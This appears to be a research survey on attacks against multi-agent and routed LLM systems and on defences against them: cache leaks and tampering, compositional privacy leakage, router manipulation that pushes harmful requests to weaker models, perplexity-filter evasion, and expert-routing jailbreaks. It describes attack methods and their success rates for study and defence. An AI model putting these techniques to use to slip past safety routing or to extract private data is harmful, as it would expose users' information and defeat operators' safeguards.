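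Services that reuse cached prompts across customers also leak information through timing, because a faster reply shows that a guess matches the start of someone else's prompt. Some systems reuse text only in blocks of 16 tokens, so an attacker has to guess a whole block at once. Luo and colleagues regard the attack as impractical for this reason, since nobody could guess 16 random tokens. But an attacker who already knows most of a block, for example because it comes from a standard letter with one unknown name, has much less to guess.

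Providers can prevent the leak by not sharing caches between users. In *CACHEPRUNE*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that this made the wait for the first word up to 14 times longer on Mistral-7B with a 10,000-token prompt. They argue that most of this delay is unnecessary. In one set of prompts containing retrieved documents, an automatic detector marked only 0.2% of the tokens as personal information. Their system shares the cached entries for the other tokens, which made the first word arrive up to 4.5 times sooner than with no sharing.

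Any private detail the detector misses remains exposed. An attacker might also infer a hidden detail from the words around it. In Wu and colleagues' tests, such inference recovered 2.2% of the details exactly and 6.4% in meaning.

### Agents that pass caches instead of text

Agents normally send each other text, but some newer systems, such as LatentMAS, pass the KV cache instead. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) tested this on 65 questions, dividing the evidence for each among several specialist agents. A coordinator answered 22 questions correctly when it received the specialists' caches and 15 when it received text. This difference is statistically weak, though a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers supports it better. Longer tests on other questions also favoured caches.

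A cache contains everything the sending agent has read, including private instructions and documents that it would never have put in a text message. The receiving agent is also ideally placed to carry out Luo and colleagues' attacks. It can use the cache only if its own model closely matches the sender's, so it already has the weights that the collision attack needs. The injection attack involves continuing from another agent's cache, which the receiver already does in normal operation.

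In *LCGuard*, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) measured this leak by training a decoder to reconstruct each agent's private input from the caches. The attack success rate was 87.1% with four Qwen3-4B agents working in sequence on PrivacyLens, a privacy benchmark. The defence, LCGuard, transforms each cache before an agent sends it. Like the modules for split inference, it is trained against an adversary to keep what the next agent needs and remove what the decoder can use.

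LCGuard lowered the attack success rate to 21.6%. The task score fell only from 0.72 to 0.71, and the helpfulness score fell from 0.78 to 0.71. On another benchmark, AgentLeak, the attack success rate fell from 88% to 25.9%, with a similar loss in performance. Training against an adversary that sees all the caches worked better than protecting each agent separately, probably because an adversary can combine several caches to recover information that is mostly hidden in each one.

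About one attack in five still succeeded, and that rate is reliable only if the decoder is close to the best an attacker could build. It may not be, because in Noorbakhsh and colleagues' work on adapters, the adversary used in training recovered far less than a new attacker could.

### Tampered caches behind normal text

Nobody can read a cache to check it, so it is also a good place to hide sabotage. In Brito and Baquero's system, each specialist sends a short written statement along with its cache. A verifier checks the statements, but the coordinator relies heavily on the caches. Removing one essential specialist's cache changed the answer to 10 of 21 questions that the system had answered correctly.

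An attacker who controls a specialist can alter the cache without changing the specialist's statement. Replacing parts of the cache with random numbers, or multiplying them by eight, reduced the coordinator's accuracy almost to zero, and the verifier did not detect the changes. A filter that rejects caches with unusually large values stopped these crude attacks. Brito and Baquero then gave the attacker full knowledge of the coordinator's model and had it search for harmful changes that kept the values at a normal size. The number of correct answers on the 65 questions fell from 21 to 5, and the filter caught none of the altered caches. On 100 questions from another test, the number fell from 47 to 16.

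Rules such as Krum, which discard outliers in federated learning, don't transfer easily to this setting. An honest specialist's cache may look unusual because it contains evidence that no other specialist has.

These attacks mostly ruin the coordinator's answer. Steering it towards a particular false answer worked only some of the time. *KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) describes an earlier attack, DiffMean, that calculates the average difference between caches from normal runs and caches from runs that a malicious text had disrupted. The attacker can reuse this difference by adding it to new caches, where it kept 92% of its harmful effect on questions that the attacker had not used to build it.

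### Signatures and watermarks

Brito and Baquero address this by signing each cache with an HMAC, a checksum that only someone with a secret key can compute. The HMAC covers the cache, the written statement, and the identity of the specialist and session, so nobody can change or replace any part without detection. The check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. The coordinator can ignore a rejected cache or fall back on the written statement.

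KVMARK puts the proof that a cache is genuine inside the cache itself. For example, if the secret pattern is +, −, −, +, the sender adds 0.1 to the first and fourth cache values and subtracts 0.1 from the second and third. The checker multiplies the values it receives by the same pattern and adds up the results. The four changes contribute +0.4, while the ordinary values tend to cancel out when the pattern is long. Someone without the key can't see the pattern, and tampering disturbs it. The key depends on the input, so an attacker can't reuse an old cache for a new question.

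In a chain of four agents, KVMARK verified all 1,500 honest transfers. When Beheshti and Xu altered 17 of the model's 36 layers, it identified exactly those 17. It also rejected 99.8% of reused caches. The watermark did not measurably reduce accuracy, which was 92.4% on a set of mathematics questions with it and 92.0% without it.

An HMAC reliably detects tampering between two agents and leaves the cache unchanged. The watermark's main advantage is that it survives further processing, so a monitor can still check an early agent's contribution several steps later. In Beheshti and Xu's tests, this check worked in all 500 cases after three transfers.

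A compromised agent is harder to stop because each agent in KVMARK holds its own key and can use it to watermark a poisoned cache correctly. Brito and Baquero left the same gap, in which a malicious specialist signs its own poisoned cache, although Beheshti and Xu present the watermark as a way to close it. Checking the earlier agents' watermarks would reveal damage to their parts of the cache, but not false content that the compromised agent adds as its own.

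## Private facts revealed by combining harmless outputs

Compositional leakage occurs when several outputs together reveal a private fact that none of them reveals alone. An agent can contribute to this leakage even if it protects its messages and caches perfectly, because its answers can be combined with another agent's. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) defined and measured compositional leakage in multi-agent systems in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*.

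### Three answers and one diagnosis

Suppose a manager's assistant at a company with 200 employees queries three other agents. The health plan's pharmacy agent reports that one employee, whom it doesn't name, collected an HIV medicine on three dates in March. The calendar agent lists the eight employees who were out of the office on all three mornings. The expenses agent lists the five who claimed for parking near the pharmacy on those days. Only Anna is on both lists, which suggests that she collected the medicine.

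Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, set three conditions for this kind of leak. The fact must be sensitive, no single output must be enough to infer it, and at least two outputs together must be enough. Anna's case meets all three. The pharmacy's answer could refer to any of 200 employees. The calendar narrows this to 8, and the expenses leave only Anna. The calendar and expenses lists contain nothing about health.

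The definition leaves open how certain the asker must be. Some managers would act on a 1 in 8 chance that a suspicion is right, but Qiao and colleagues count a fact as inferable only if a judging procedure finds that the outputs support it with high confidence. The definition also depends on what the asker already knows, so an answer that is harmless when given to one person can reveal a private fact to another. A manager who saw Anna at the pharmacy on all three dates needs only the pharmacy's answer.

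In compositional leakage, no single message contains the secret, unlike in two other kinds of disclosure, where an inspector could find it in one message. The first is direct disclosure by one agent, which would have happened if the pharmacy agent had named Anna. A filter on that agent's output could stop it. The second is disclosure in an internal message. For example, the pharmacy agent might send Anna's full prescription to the expenses agent, which then reports only the price to the manager. The manager never sees the diagnosis, but the expenses agent now has it without needing it.

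Compositional leakage can also happen with a single model. In an example from Qiao and colleagues, an assistant preparing an expense report finds a restaurant bill in the user's bank statement, a matching lunch in their calendar, a recruiter at a competitor in their contacts, and a search about non-compete clauses in their search history. It infers that the user may be looking for a new job and includes this in the report to the user's manager. Splitting the data among several agents makes such leaks harder to notice, because no defender sees the whole pattern. A single agent holding all of one person's records could at least notice that a series of questions was converging on that person.

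### Contextual integrity

Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, introduced in 2004, a disclosure is wrong when it breaks the norms of the setting in which someone gave the information. For example, a patient expects her pharmacist to discuss her prescription with her doctor but not with her manager. Whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on the kind of information, whom it concerns, who sends it, who receives it, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence. Changing any one of these can make an acceptable disclosure wrong.

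The theory explains what went wrong in Anna's case, but it doesn't make the leak easy to catch. Managers may normally see who is out of the office and who claims for parking, so sharing those answers breaks no norm. The breach occurred when a manager learned a diagnosis that no agent had sent. An agent that checks only the content of its own message will approve it, so the check must also cover what the recipient can work out from the message.

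Models have trouble protecting even information that is sensitive on its own. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) cites a study in which models correctly identified sensitive content 98% of the time but still leaked it in about a third of interactions. *AgentCIScope* (2026) reports that agents protect passwords and legal identifiers better than facts about behaviour and context, such as travel bookings. Someone could piece together a diagnosis from facts of this second kind.

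### How much leaks when tables are split

Patil and colleagues built 119 synthetic scenarios in which each defending agent holds one table. One table might match customer numbers to names, another might list what each customer bought, and a third might list the conditions in insurance claims. Joining the tables shows that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, so he may be worried about his heart. The researchers also included harmless questions that require the same kind of joining, to check whether a defence blocks useful work.

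The researchers give the adversary a correct plan for what to ask. In one scenario, it looks up in its own notes which employee numbers were on flights to Honolulu. It then asks one agent how those employees paid, a second for their names and departments, and a third whether anyone approved the trips. A language model, Qwen3-32B, turns the plan into questions and sees each answer before asking the next question. Because the plan is correct, the results miss little leakage through bad planning, but a stronger model might extract more by asking more skilfully.

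Without a special defence, agents running on Qwen3-32B let 69% of harmful inferences and 69% of harmless ones succeed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, both figures were 66%. These agents did not distinguish between harmful and harmless questions, which is unsurprising, since nobody had told them which combinations were sensitive.

In the first proposed defence, each agent tries to infer the asker's aim. It reads the asker's earlier questions, estimates what the asker now knows, and refuses to answer if the asker seems to be collecting every part of a sensitive combination. In the second, the agents share a record of the asker's questions and the replies, then vote on whether to answer, and a single vote against is enough to block the answer.

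The table shows the share of harmful inferences blocked, followed by the share of harmless ones that succeeded.

| What the defending agents do | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Also know the sensitive combination and past questions | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Also reason about the asker's aim | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
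| Decide alone, but vote several times | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| Consult each other | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

Patil and colleagues conclude that consultation gives the best balance. If we average the two percentages, this is true for Gemini, at 79.8%. For Qwen, an agent voting alone did slightly better than consultation (78.7% against 78.4%). For GPT-5, knowing the combination and the past questions also worked slightly better than consultation (78.0% against 77.2%). With 119 scenarios, such small differences mean little. There is good evidence that agents can block these inferences once they know what to protect, but only weak evidence that they need to consult each other to do it.

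It is also hard to know in advance what to protect. Every defence except plain step-by-step reasoning gives the agents a description of the sensitive combination, so somebody at Anna's company would have had to foresee that pharmacy dates, absences and parking claims should never reach the same person.

### Consulting spreads information too

Consultation creates its own privacy risk. Before the calendar agent answers the manager's assistant, it receives the assistant's earlier questions and the other agents' replies, which together give it enough information to identify Anna. If an attacker has compromised the calendar agent, the defence itself reveals the secret to the attacker.

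The question itself may be private. An employee who asks the pharmacy agent about their own HIV medicine would not want the question passed to the expenses agent. In terms of contextual integrity, consulting that agent sends health information to a recipient with no reason to have it.

Patil and colleagues leave the agents' private tables out of the shared record, which limits what sharing it exposes. But they measured only what the adversary learned, not what the defenders learned about each other's data or about honest askers. Giving the record to a single monitor would reduce the number of agents that see it, but that monitor would see everything, because any defence that looks for a pattern across agents has to let some party see the pattern.

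### Does it happen when nobody arranges it?

Researchers built these experiments by splitting a secret into pieces, so high leakage rates show that such leaks can happen but not how often they occur in real use. Qiao and colleagues, who note this limit, built 1,000 ordinary tasks this way for single agents with several tools. Six models, including GPT-5.4, completed 98% of the tasks on average and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%, with no attacker involved. Telling the models to be careful helped only a little.

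Ogundoyin and Ikram tested for compositional leakage in 485 scenarios not designed to produce it. They ran teams of two to ten agents on Qwen3-32B and, for every pair of agents in which neither had the secret, checked whether the pair's combined information revealed it. A judging model flagged 503 of 172,949 pairs, but a manual check rejected all of them. In 443 pairs there was no evidence of the true value, and in the other 60 one agent already had it word for word.

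The two sets of results are compatible. Many of the secrets in these scenarios were facts like account numbers, which can't be inferred from data like a calendar. The test also covered only pairs of agents, while identifying Anna takes three. Compositional leakage needs data that share a link, such as a date or a customer number. Without such links, direct disclosure is probably the larger risk.

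### AgentLeak and the messages users never see

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measures direct disclosure inside systems of two agents, a coordinator and a worker. Its 1,000 scenarios cover healthcare, finance, law and company administration. A typical scenario contains 29 private fields, of which the task requires 3. A message counts as a leak if it includes any of the other fields, even in paraphrase. Each of five models ran every scenario twice, once with a single agent and once with two, which produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

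Messages between the agents leaked private data in 68.8% of runs, and final outputs did in 27.2%. In 41.7% of runs, an internal channel leaked but the final output did not, so an auditor who read only the final output would have missed the leak. A single agent leaked in 43.2% of its final outputs, so using two agents made the final output safer but exposed more data internally. The researchers suggest that the more structured prompts used with two agents may explain part of the improvement.

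The rates varied between models, with internal messages leaking in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% with Mistral Large. All five models date from 2024, so the averages are weak evidence about current ones, but every model leaked more in internal messages than in its final output.

In this benchmark, El Yagoubi and colleagues define a leak as any sharing beyond what the task requires, even between two agents that the same company runs on the same machine. The 68.8% is therefore not the share of runs in which an outsider obtained private data. Such sharing may still violate data-protection rules that require companies to minimise internal sharing, and it gives an intruder more to find.

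The figure also doesn't measure compositional leakage. *InferPriv* (2026) points out that AgentLeak and similar benchmarks count only facts that appear directly, not those a reader could infer from cues. A system could therefore show no leakage on AgentLeak and still let a reader infer Anna's diagnosis.

The 68.8% rate also depends heavily on the test conditions. In a smaller test of four common agent frameworks, with no attacker, internal messages leaked in 28% to 35% of runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacks in the main experiment, but in their own breakdown the rate there was 69.3% without attacks and 66.3% under the strongest ones. The choice of scenarios or software probably matters more.

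Ordinary filters did not reduce leaks in internal messages. One filter cut leaks in final outputs from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%, because it did not process those messages. When the researchers applied similar filtering inside the system, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

### Adding up privacy losses

Combining harmless data releases could reveal private facts before language models existed. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives the example of two hospitals that publish anonymised patient lists. Alice's employer knows her age and postcode, and that she visited both hospitals. Four records in one list and six in the other could be hers. AIDS is the only diagnosis that appears in both groups, so the employer can infer that she has it.

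The k-anonymity rule requires each record to look the same as at least k − 1 others, apart from the sensitive detail. Each list meets this requirement separately, but the two together do not. Differential privacy still gives a guarantee after several releases. If n releases each have a privacy loss of at most ε, their combined loss is at most nε.

This follows from the definition. Adding one person's data can multiply the probability of the first output by at most e^ε, and the probability of the second, given the first, by at most e^ε again. For k outputs, the factors multiply to at most e^(kε). If three agents each answer with ε = 0.5, the total ε is 1.5, so an outcome with a probability of 1% without Anna's data can rise to at most about 4.5% with it. This limit holds however the asker combines the answers and whatever else the asker knows. After 100 such answers, however, the total ε is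 50, and the guarantee no longer limits anything in practice.

### A bound for agents in sequence

In *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) look for a similar rule for pipelines, in which each agent passes its output to the next. They measure leakage by mutual information, I(X; Y), which is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. An output that fully reveals a fair coin toss carries 1 bit of information about it, and an unrelated output carries 0.

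Let agent i have a secret Sᵢ and produce an output Oᵢ that reveals at most εᵢ about that secret. For N agents, they prove that the final output satisfies

I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ 2^(N−1)ε₁ + 2^(N−2)ε₂ + … + ε_N

If five agents can each leak at most 0.1 bits, the final output could reveal up to 3.1 bits. The first agent's leakage counts sixteen times as much as the last one's, so the researchers recommend the strictest protection early in the pipeline.

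The proof assumes that the secrets are independent of each other and that a secret can influence later agents only through the output passed along. The bound covers an adversary who sees only the final output.

Under these assumptions, a much smaller bound also holds. What agent i's output reveals about all the secrets so far has two parts. One concerns its own secret and is at most εᵢ. The other concerns the earlier secrets and can't exceed what the previous output already revealed, because agent i learned about them only from that output. So

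I(Oᵢ; S₁, …, Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ + I(Oᵢ₋₁; S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁)

Applying this from the first agent to the last gives ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N, or 0.5 bits in the example. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri use the same facts in their proof but count the earlier leakage again at each step, which produces the doubling. The bound is therefore not evidence that leakage grows exponentially with the number of agents.

Their experiments don't show exponential growth either. On medical questions with LLaMA-7B, average leakage per agent rose steadily, from 0.49 with two agents to 0.70 with three, 0.90 with four and 1.05 with five. These figures measure leakage in each agent's own output, while the theorem concerns the final output. There is better support for their training method, which penalises leakage at every agent. With five agents, it cut average leakage to 0.14 and raised the share of inference attacks blocked from 21% to 70%,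 while success on ordinary questions fell from 87% to 81%.

The bound does not apply to Anna's case. The three agents hold records of the same trips, so their secrets are not independent, and the manager's assistant sees three answers instead of one final output.

### Why text resists guarantees

Differential privacy requires randomized answers. A pharmacy can add noise to a count of prescriptions and still publish a useful figure, but a calendar agent that must say correctly whether Anna is free at ten o'clock cannot add noise. If its answer depends on her data and is always correct, it does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε. It is also hard to define which parts of a text are one person's data. A meeting summary may mention several people or describe someone without naming them, so it is unclear what removing "Anna's record" would mean.

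Mutual information applies to any output, but nobody can calculate it exactly for text. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri train a small network to estimate it, and this kind of estimate approaches the true value from below. A low estimate therefore can't prove that an agent stays within its limit, because the network may have missed a leak. Mutual information is also an average, so it can be low even when some runs reveal a secret completely. An agent that fully reveals a yes-or-no secret in one run out of 100, and nothing otherwise, leaks only about 0.01 bits on average.

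Rules without a mathematical guarantee face a related difficulty, because software must first recognise a private fact in prose. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter that hides a detail only from agents without permission to see it. It reduced the rate of unauthorised disclosure from 96.7% to 29.3% and preserved 94.1% of permitted disclosures. Redacting everything sensitive preserved only 20.5% of them. Of the remaining unauthorised disclosures, 95.5% were details the filter's detector had missed.

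Even a perfect detector of this kind would pass all three answers about Anna. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) surveyed the available protections and found that only information-flow control covers both compositional leakage and the inference of private facts across several sessions. Information-flow control labels data and restricts where each label may go. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that such restrictions must also apply to what an agent infers from the data, and describes the existing proposals for this as directions rather than settled answers.

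## Attacks on the choice of which model answers

A router usually chooses a model before any model has read the query, so an attacker can interfere with the choice without attacking the models. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) introduced the property of "control plane integrity", where the control plane is the software that directs work among several models. Routing has this property if the choice depends on what the query needs and not on wording that an attacker added to influence it.

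The integrity of routing is separate from the robustness of the models. Suppose a router chooses between a cheaper model and an expensive one, and a user puts a string of nonsense in front of a simple sum. Both models would ignore the nonsense and answer correctly, so both are robust to it. But the nonsense makes the query look difficult, so the router sends it to the expensive model and the operator pays more than necessary.

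### Scores, thresholds and three aims

A typical router gives each query x a difficulty score S(x) and compares it with a threshold τ:

weak model if S(x) < τ
strong model if S(x) ≥ τ

The operator sets τ by scoring a sample of ordinary queries. To send 30% of queries to the strong model, they pick the value that 30% of the sample reaches. If τ is 0.6 and a query scores 0.4, an attacker must add text that raises the score by 0.2. The scorer has to use little compute, or it would cancel the savings from routing. The threshold can also fail without an attacker. When Shafran and colleagues set it using chat questions, the routers sent about 98% of exam and maths questions to the strong model.

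*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three aims for these attacks. An attacker may steer easy queries to the strong model to raise the operator's costs, hard queries to the weak model to make the answers worse, or harmful requests to a model with weaker safeguards.

Suppose the strong model costs 10 per query and the weak one 0.5, and 30% of queries go to the strong model. The average cost is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 3.35. If an attacker makes every query go to the strong model, the average rises to 10, about three times as much. If attackers send only 5% of the queries and all of theirs go to the strong model, the average rises to about 3.68.

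Customers may also reroute their own queries to get better answers. If the operator charges 5 per query, it normally earns 1.65 on average, but it loses 5 whenever a customer forces it to use the strong model. The customer pays 5 for an answer that would cost 10 if bought directly. This motive is more believable than the one Zhang and colleagues assume for the first two aims, in which the attacker intercepts other people's queries and adds text to them. Someone who can do that could also read or rewrite the queries, which is usually worse.

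### Added text that works on any query

Shafran and colleagues searched for a short piece of text that raises the score of whatever query follows it. Their program starts with ten arbitrary tokens, tries replacements for one token at a time, and keeps the version that the router scores highest. The search doesn't depend on a particular query, so an attacker can run it once and reuse the text.

The method was tested on four open-source routers. One compares the query with past queries, one uses matrix factorisation (a learned formula for how well each model suits a query), one is a small text classifier, and one is a fine-tuned language model. Each was set to send about half of the queries to the strong model. When the attacker knew the router, the added text moved 73% to 100% of the queries that would have gone to the weak model to the strong one, and never moved a query the other way.

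The models mostly ignored the added text, and answers improved where the strong model was much better than the weak one. With GPT-4 as the strong model, accuracy on school maths problems rose from 62–68% to 85–90%.

Telling the router that a query is complex worked poorly. On the matrix-factorisation router, such instructions never moved a query up to the stronger model and moved many down to the weaker one. The attacker is therefore exploiting how a classifier scores text and, unlike in prompt injection, doesn't need it to follow an instruction.

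An attacker who can't see the target router can prepare the text using a different one. This method redirected about 70% of the weak model's queries on average, compared with 94% when the attacker knew the router. In late 2024, Shafran and colleagues also tested 40 texts prepared on the open-source routers against three commercial services, using 72 open-ended questions.

| Service | Queries sent to the strongest model used, without attack | Effect of the added text on the other queries |
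|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | Moved 79% to 91% of them up |
| NotDiamond | 82% | Moved 15% to 21% of them up |
| OpenRouter | 4% | 9 of the 40 texts moved all of them up, and the rest had no effect |

The attack multiplied the cost by about 1.7 on Unify and, when it worked, by more than 8 on OpenRouter. The attack was less effective on NotDiamond, partly because NotDiamond already sent most queries to the expensive model. These services may well have changed since, but the results show that an attacker didn't need to know how they worked.

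### Why filtering odd text is not enough

The added text is gibberish, so a filter might catch it by its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. In one test on maths problems, such a filter caught 97% of the altered queries and wrongly flagged 3% of the ordinary ones.

The attacker can include the filter in the search. Instead of looking for the text c with the highest router score, the attacker looks for the highest value of

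S(c) − α · |P(c) − ρ|

Here P(c) is the text's perplexity, ρ is the perplexity of ordinary queries, and α is the weight the attacker gives to the difference between them. With the new texts, the filter caught none of the altered queries in that test at the same threshold. The texts still moved 51% to 100% of the weak model's queries to the strong model, depending on the router and the questions. Minimizing perplexity would be a mistake for the attacker, because unusually predictable text also stands out.

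The added text can be readable rather than gibberish. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that Lin and colleagues published in 2025, in which a language model writes an introduction that resembles difficult questions. A perplexity filter didn't stop this attack at all.

### When the weak model is also less safe

Zhang and colleagues tested attacks with all three aims on the same four routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral as the weak one. Pushing queries to the strong model was easiest, with success rates above 85% in most cases when the attacker could see the router's scores. Pushing queries to the weak model usually succeeded less than 60% of the time, probably because almost any added text makes a query look more complex and so makes the router more likely to choose the strong model.

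The safety test used 50 harmful requests, each asked directly and in four jailbreak versions, for a total of 250 prompts. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of them, and Mixtral to 76%. The table shows the results when the attacker could see the router's scores.

| Router | Sent to Mixtral, before and under attack | Answered harmfully, before and under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 50% / 96% | 43% / 73% |
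| Similarity to past queries | 50% / 73% | 45% / 59% |
| Text classifier | 50% / 61% | 45% / 52% |
| Language model | 50% / 48% | 40% / 40% |

Many of the harmful answers would have occurred without an attack on the router. If each model receives half of the prompts, we would expect about 43% of answers to be harmful, the average of the two models' rates of 10.4% and 76%. Adding Mixtral to the system therefore raised the rate by about 33 points, and the most successful rerouting attack added another 30. This attack had no effect on the language-model router, but the readable introduction raised that router's rate to 51%.

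In a blog post cited by Zhang and colleagues, the security company Adversa AI reports that a short phrase asking for a quick reply made the router in GPT-5, a widely used product, send harmful requests to a less secure model. This is one company's account, but it is consistent with the laboratory results.

### How well RerouteGuard detects the attack

Zhang and colleagues propose a defence called RerouteGuard, a small classifier that screens each query before it reaches the router. It compares the query with each of four ordinary ones, checks whether the two are of the same kind, and blocks the query if most of the comparisons suggest an attack. A version without these comparisons, which classified each query by itself, wrongly flagged more than 85% of ordinary exam and maths questions.

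RerouteGuard detected nearly 100% of the altered queries in all the main tests and takes about 0.009 seconds per query. Zhang and colleagues give its average false-alarm rate as below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. In a separate test, it wrongly blocked about 4% of genuinely difficult questions, which most need the strong model.

Even the lower rate could be a problem if attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 queries are attacks. RerouteGuard would catch all 100, but at a false-alarm rate of 2.5% it would also block about 2,500 ordinary queries. The operator could send flagged queries to the weak model instead of blocking them. This would stop customers from getting the strong model for less money, but it would help attackers who want a harmful request to reach the less guarded model.

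The researchers tested RerouteGuard against attackers who knew about it. An attacker who could see its scores succeeded 0% of the time, and one with full access to its internal workings succeeded 26% to 32% of the time, compared with 86% to 99% without the guard. These are good results, but the team that built the defence also designed the attacks on it, and other defences have failed once outsiders adapted their attacks to them. The tests also left out the harmful prompts from the safety measurements, so they provide little evidence about the most serious of the three aims.

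Having all four routers vote on each query didn't help, because the same added text fooled most of them at once. Shared weaknesses like this also limit voting among models.

### Tokens that compete for places inside one model

A mixture of experts has its own internal router, which matches tokens with experts. In many models, each token goes to the experts that score highest for it, such as 2 of 8 in Mixtral. Expert-choice routing reverses this. Each expert picks the tokens that score highest for it from the whole batch, which is the group of queries that the computer processes together. Every expert has the same fixed capacity:

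K = (tokens in the batch × γ) / N

N is the number of experts and γ is the average number of experts per token. With 1,280 tokens, 8 experts and γ = 1, each expert takes 160 tokens. A token that no expert picks skips that layer.

A batch can contain queries from different users, so one user's tokens can take places that would have gone to another user's tokens. Hayes and colleagues used this in 2024 to make another user's answers worse. Later that year, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* that it could also reveal the other user's prompt.

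Suppose an attacker has filled all but one of an expert's places, and the next token in the victim's prompt scores 0.6. The attacker submits a guess at that token. If the guess scores 0.5 or 0.7, the higher-scoring token gets the last place regardless of order. If the guess is right, both tokens score 0.6, and the software gives the place to whichever comes first in the batch. The attacker sends the batch twice, swapping the order, and checks their own output to see whether the guess loses its place only when it comes second. If so, the guess was right, and the attacker moves on to the next token.

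The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words, using about 100 queries to the target model per token. Each token was a single letter or space, so the attacker had only 27 possibilities to try. Yona and colleagues used only the first two layers of Mixtral and switched them to expert-choice routing, which Mixtral doesn't normally use. They also rounded some of the model's numbers to make ties more likely.

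The attacker needed a copy of the model, control over the order of the batch, and a victim whose prompt kept appearing in the same batch. The number of possible paths through the experts also grows with the number of layers, from about 65,000 with two layers of eight experts to more than 4 billion with four layers. Yona and colleagues called the attack infeasible against real systems.

They mention a public implementation of expert-choice routing but name no deployed service that uses it. Published models such as GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-MoE let each token choose its experts. This rules out the exact attack, but it doesn't guarantee that users are isolated from each other, because an operator may still limit how many tokens an expert accepts and drop the rest. A service's vulnerability therefore depends on both the model's published design and how the operator runs it. As with shared caches,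 the reliable remedy is to stop one user's data from affecting how the system processes another's, even if this uses the hardware less efficiently.

### Steering tokens towards less guarded experts

If safety training affects some experts more than others, an attacker might avoid refusals by steering tokens away from the experts most involved in them. Earlier attacks changed the routing directly, which requires the attacker to run a copy of the model. *MISROUTER* (Fei, He and colleagues, 2026) tries to steer the tokens with input text alone.

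Researchers used an open model to find which experts are active when it refuses, when it complies with harmful requests, and when it answers ordinary questions well. They then searched for added text that shifts routing from the first group of experts to the other two and makes a harmful answer more likely. Finally, they sent the same text to a hosted model from the same developer.

The best evidence that routing matters comes from tests on a single open model, Qwen1.5. Text optimised only to produce a harmful answer succeeded on 76% of requests from AdvBench, and also optimising it for the routing goal raised this to 96%. Results varied greatly between models, and Misrouter succeeded only 2% of the time on Qwen3.

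Misrouter alone succeeded at most 10% of the time against six hosted models. Combined with FFA, an existing jailbreak, it succeeded about 40% of the time on average. Fei and colleagues compare this with an average of 20.8% for other attacks, but that average includes one that almost never worked. FFA alone averaged about 35%, so Misrouter added roughly 5 percentage points. The researchers could not see which experts, if any, the hosted models used, so they could not confirm that routing caused the gain.

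It is also uncertain how far safety is concentrated in particular experts. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that a few apparent "safety experts" stood out in one model, but that this concentration largely disappeared when all the experts selected for each token were counted. Its experiments also suggest that much of the refusal behaviour arises outside the experts. Choosing from the supposed safety experts still made refusals easier to suppress in that model, but not in the others tested.

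### Hiding the router, randomising it or guarding every model

Hiding the router makes attacks harder but doesn't stop them, since text prepared on one router often works on another. The results for the readable introductions probably overstate what an attacker with no access to the target routers could do, because Zhang and colleagues used all four of those routers to choose the example questions on which the introductions were based.

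Concealing which model answers may also help by making it harder for attackers to tailor an attack to that model. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, tested attackers who choose among ready-made texts for hiding malicious instructions in a tool's output. An attacker who knew which model would read the text reduced the rate at which GPT-5.4 recognised the attack by 19.6 percentage points, but no other model's recognition rate fell. However, concealment prevents customers from checking that they received the model they paid for, and makes it harder for investigators to trace a bad answer. Shafran and colleagues also expect that response times can reveal which model is in use, so concealment may not last.

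Randomising the router limits the extra cost an attacker can cause but can make safety worse. Suppose the operator ignores the score for a random 20% of queries and sends 30% of those to the strong model. An attacker who controls the score now reaches the strong model 86% of the time, and the average cost of the attacker's queries falls from 10 to 8.67. But 14% of the honest queries that need the strong model now go to the weak one. So do 14% of the harmful requests that the router would otherwise have sent to the strong model, even if the attacker adds no special text. Someone who submits such a request ten times has a 78% chance of reaching the weak model at least once.

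Randomness is more useful against prompt theft inside a mixture of experts, because that attack requires exact control of the batch. Yona and colleagues suggest, among other things, varying the experts' capacity or the order of the batch, but then the same query may not always produce the same answer.

Limiting each customer's use of the strong model controls costs more directly than randomising. If no customer can send it more than 30% of their queries, the average cost per query stays at or below 3.35 whatever text they add. Shafran and colleagues suggest a less strict version that adjusts the threshold for each user. Both versions penalise customers whose questions really are difficult, and the less strict one fails if an attacker keeps opening new accounts.

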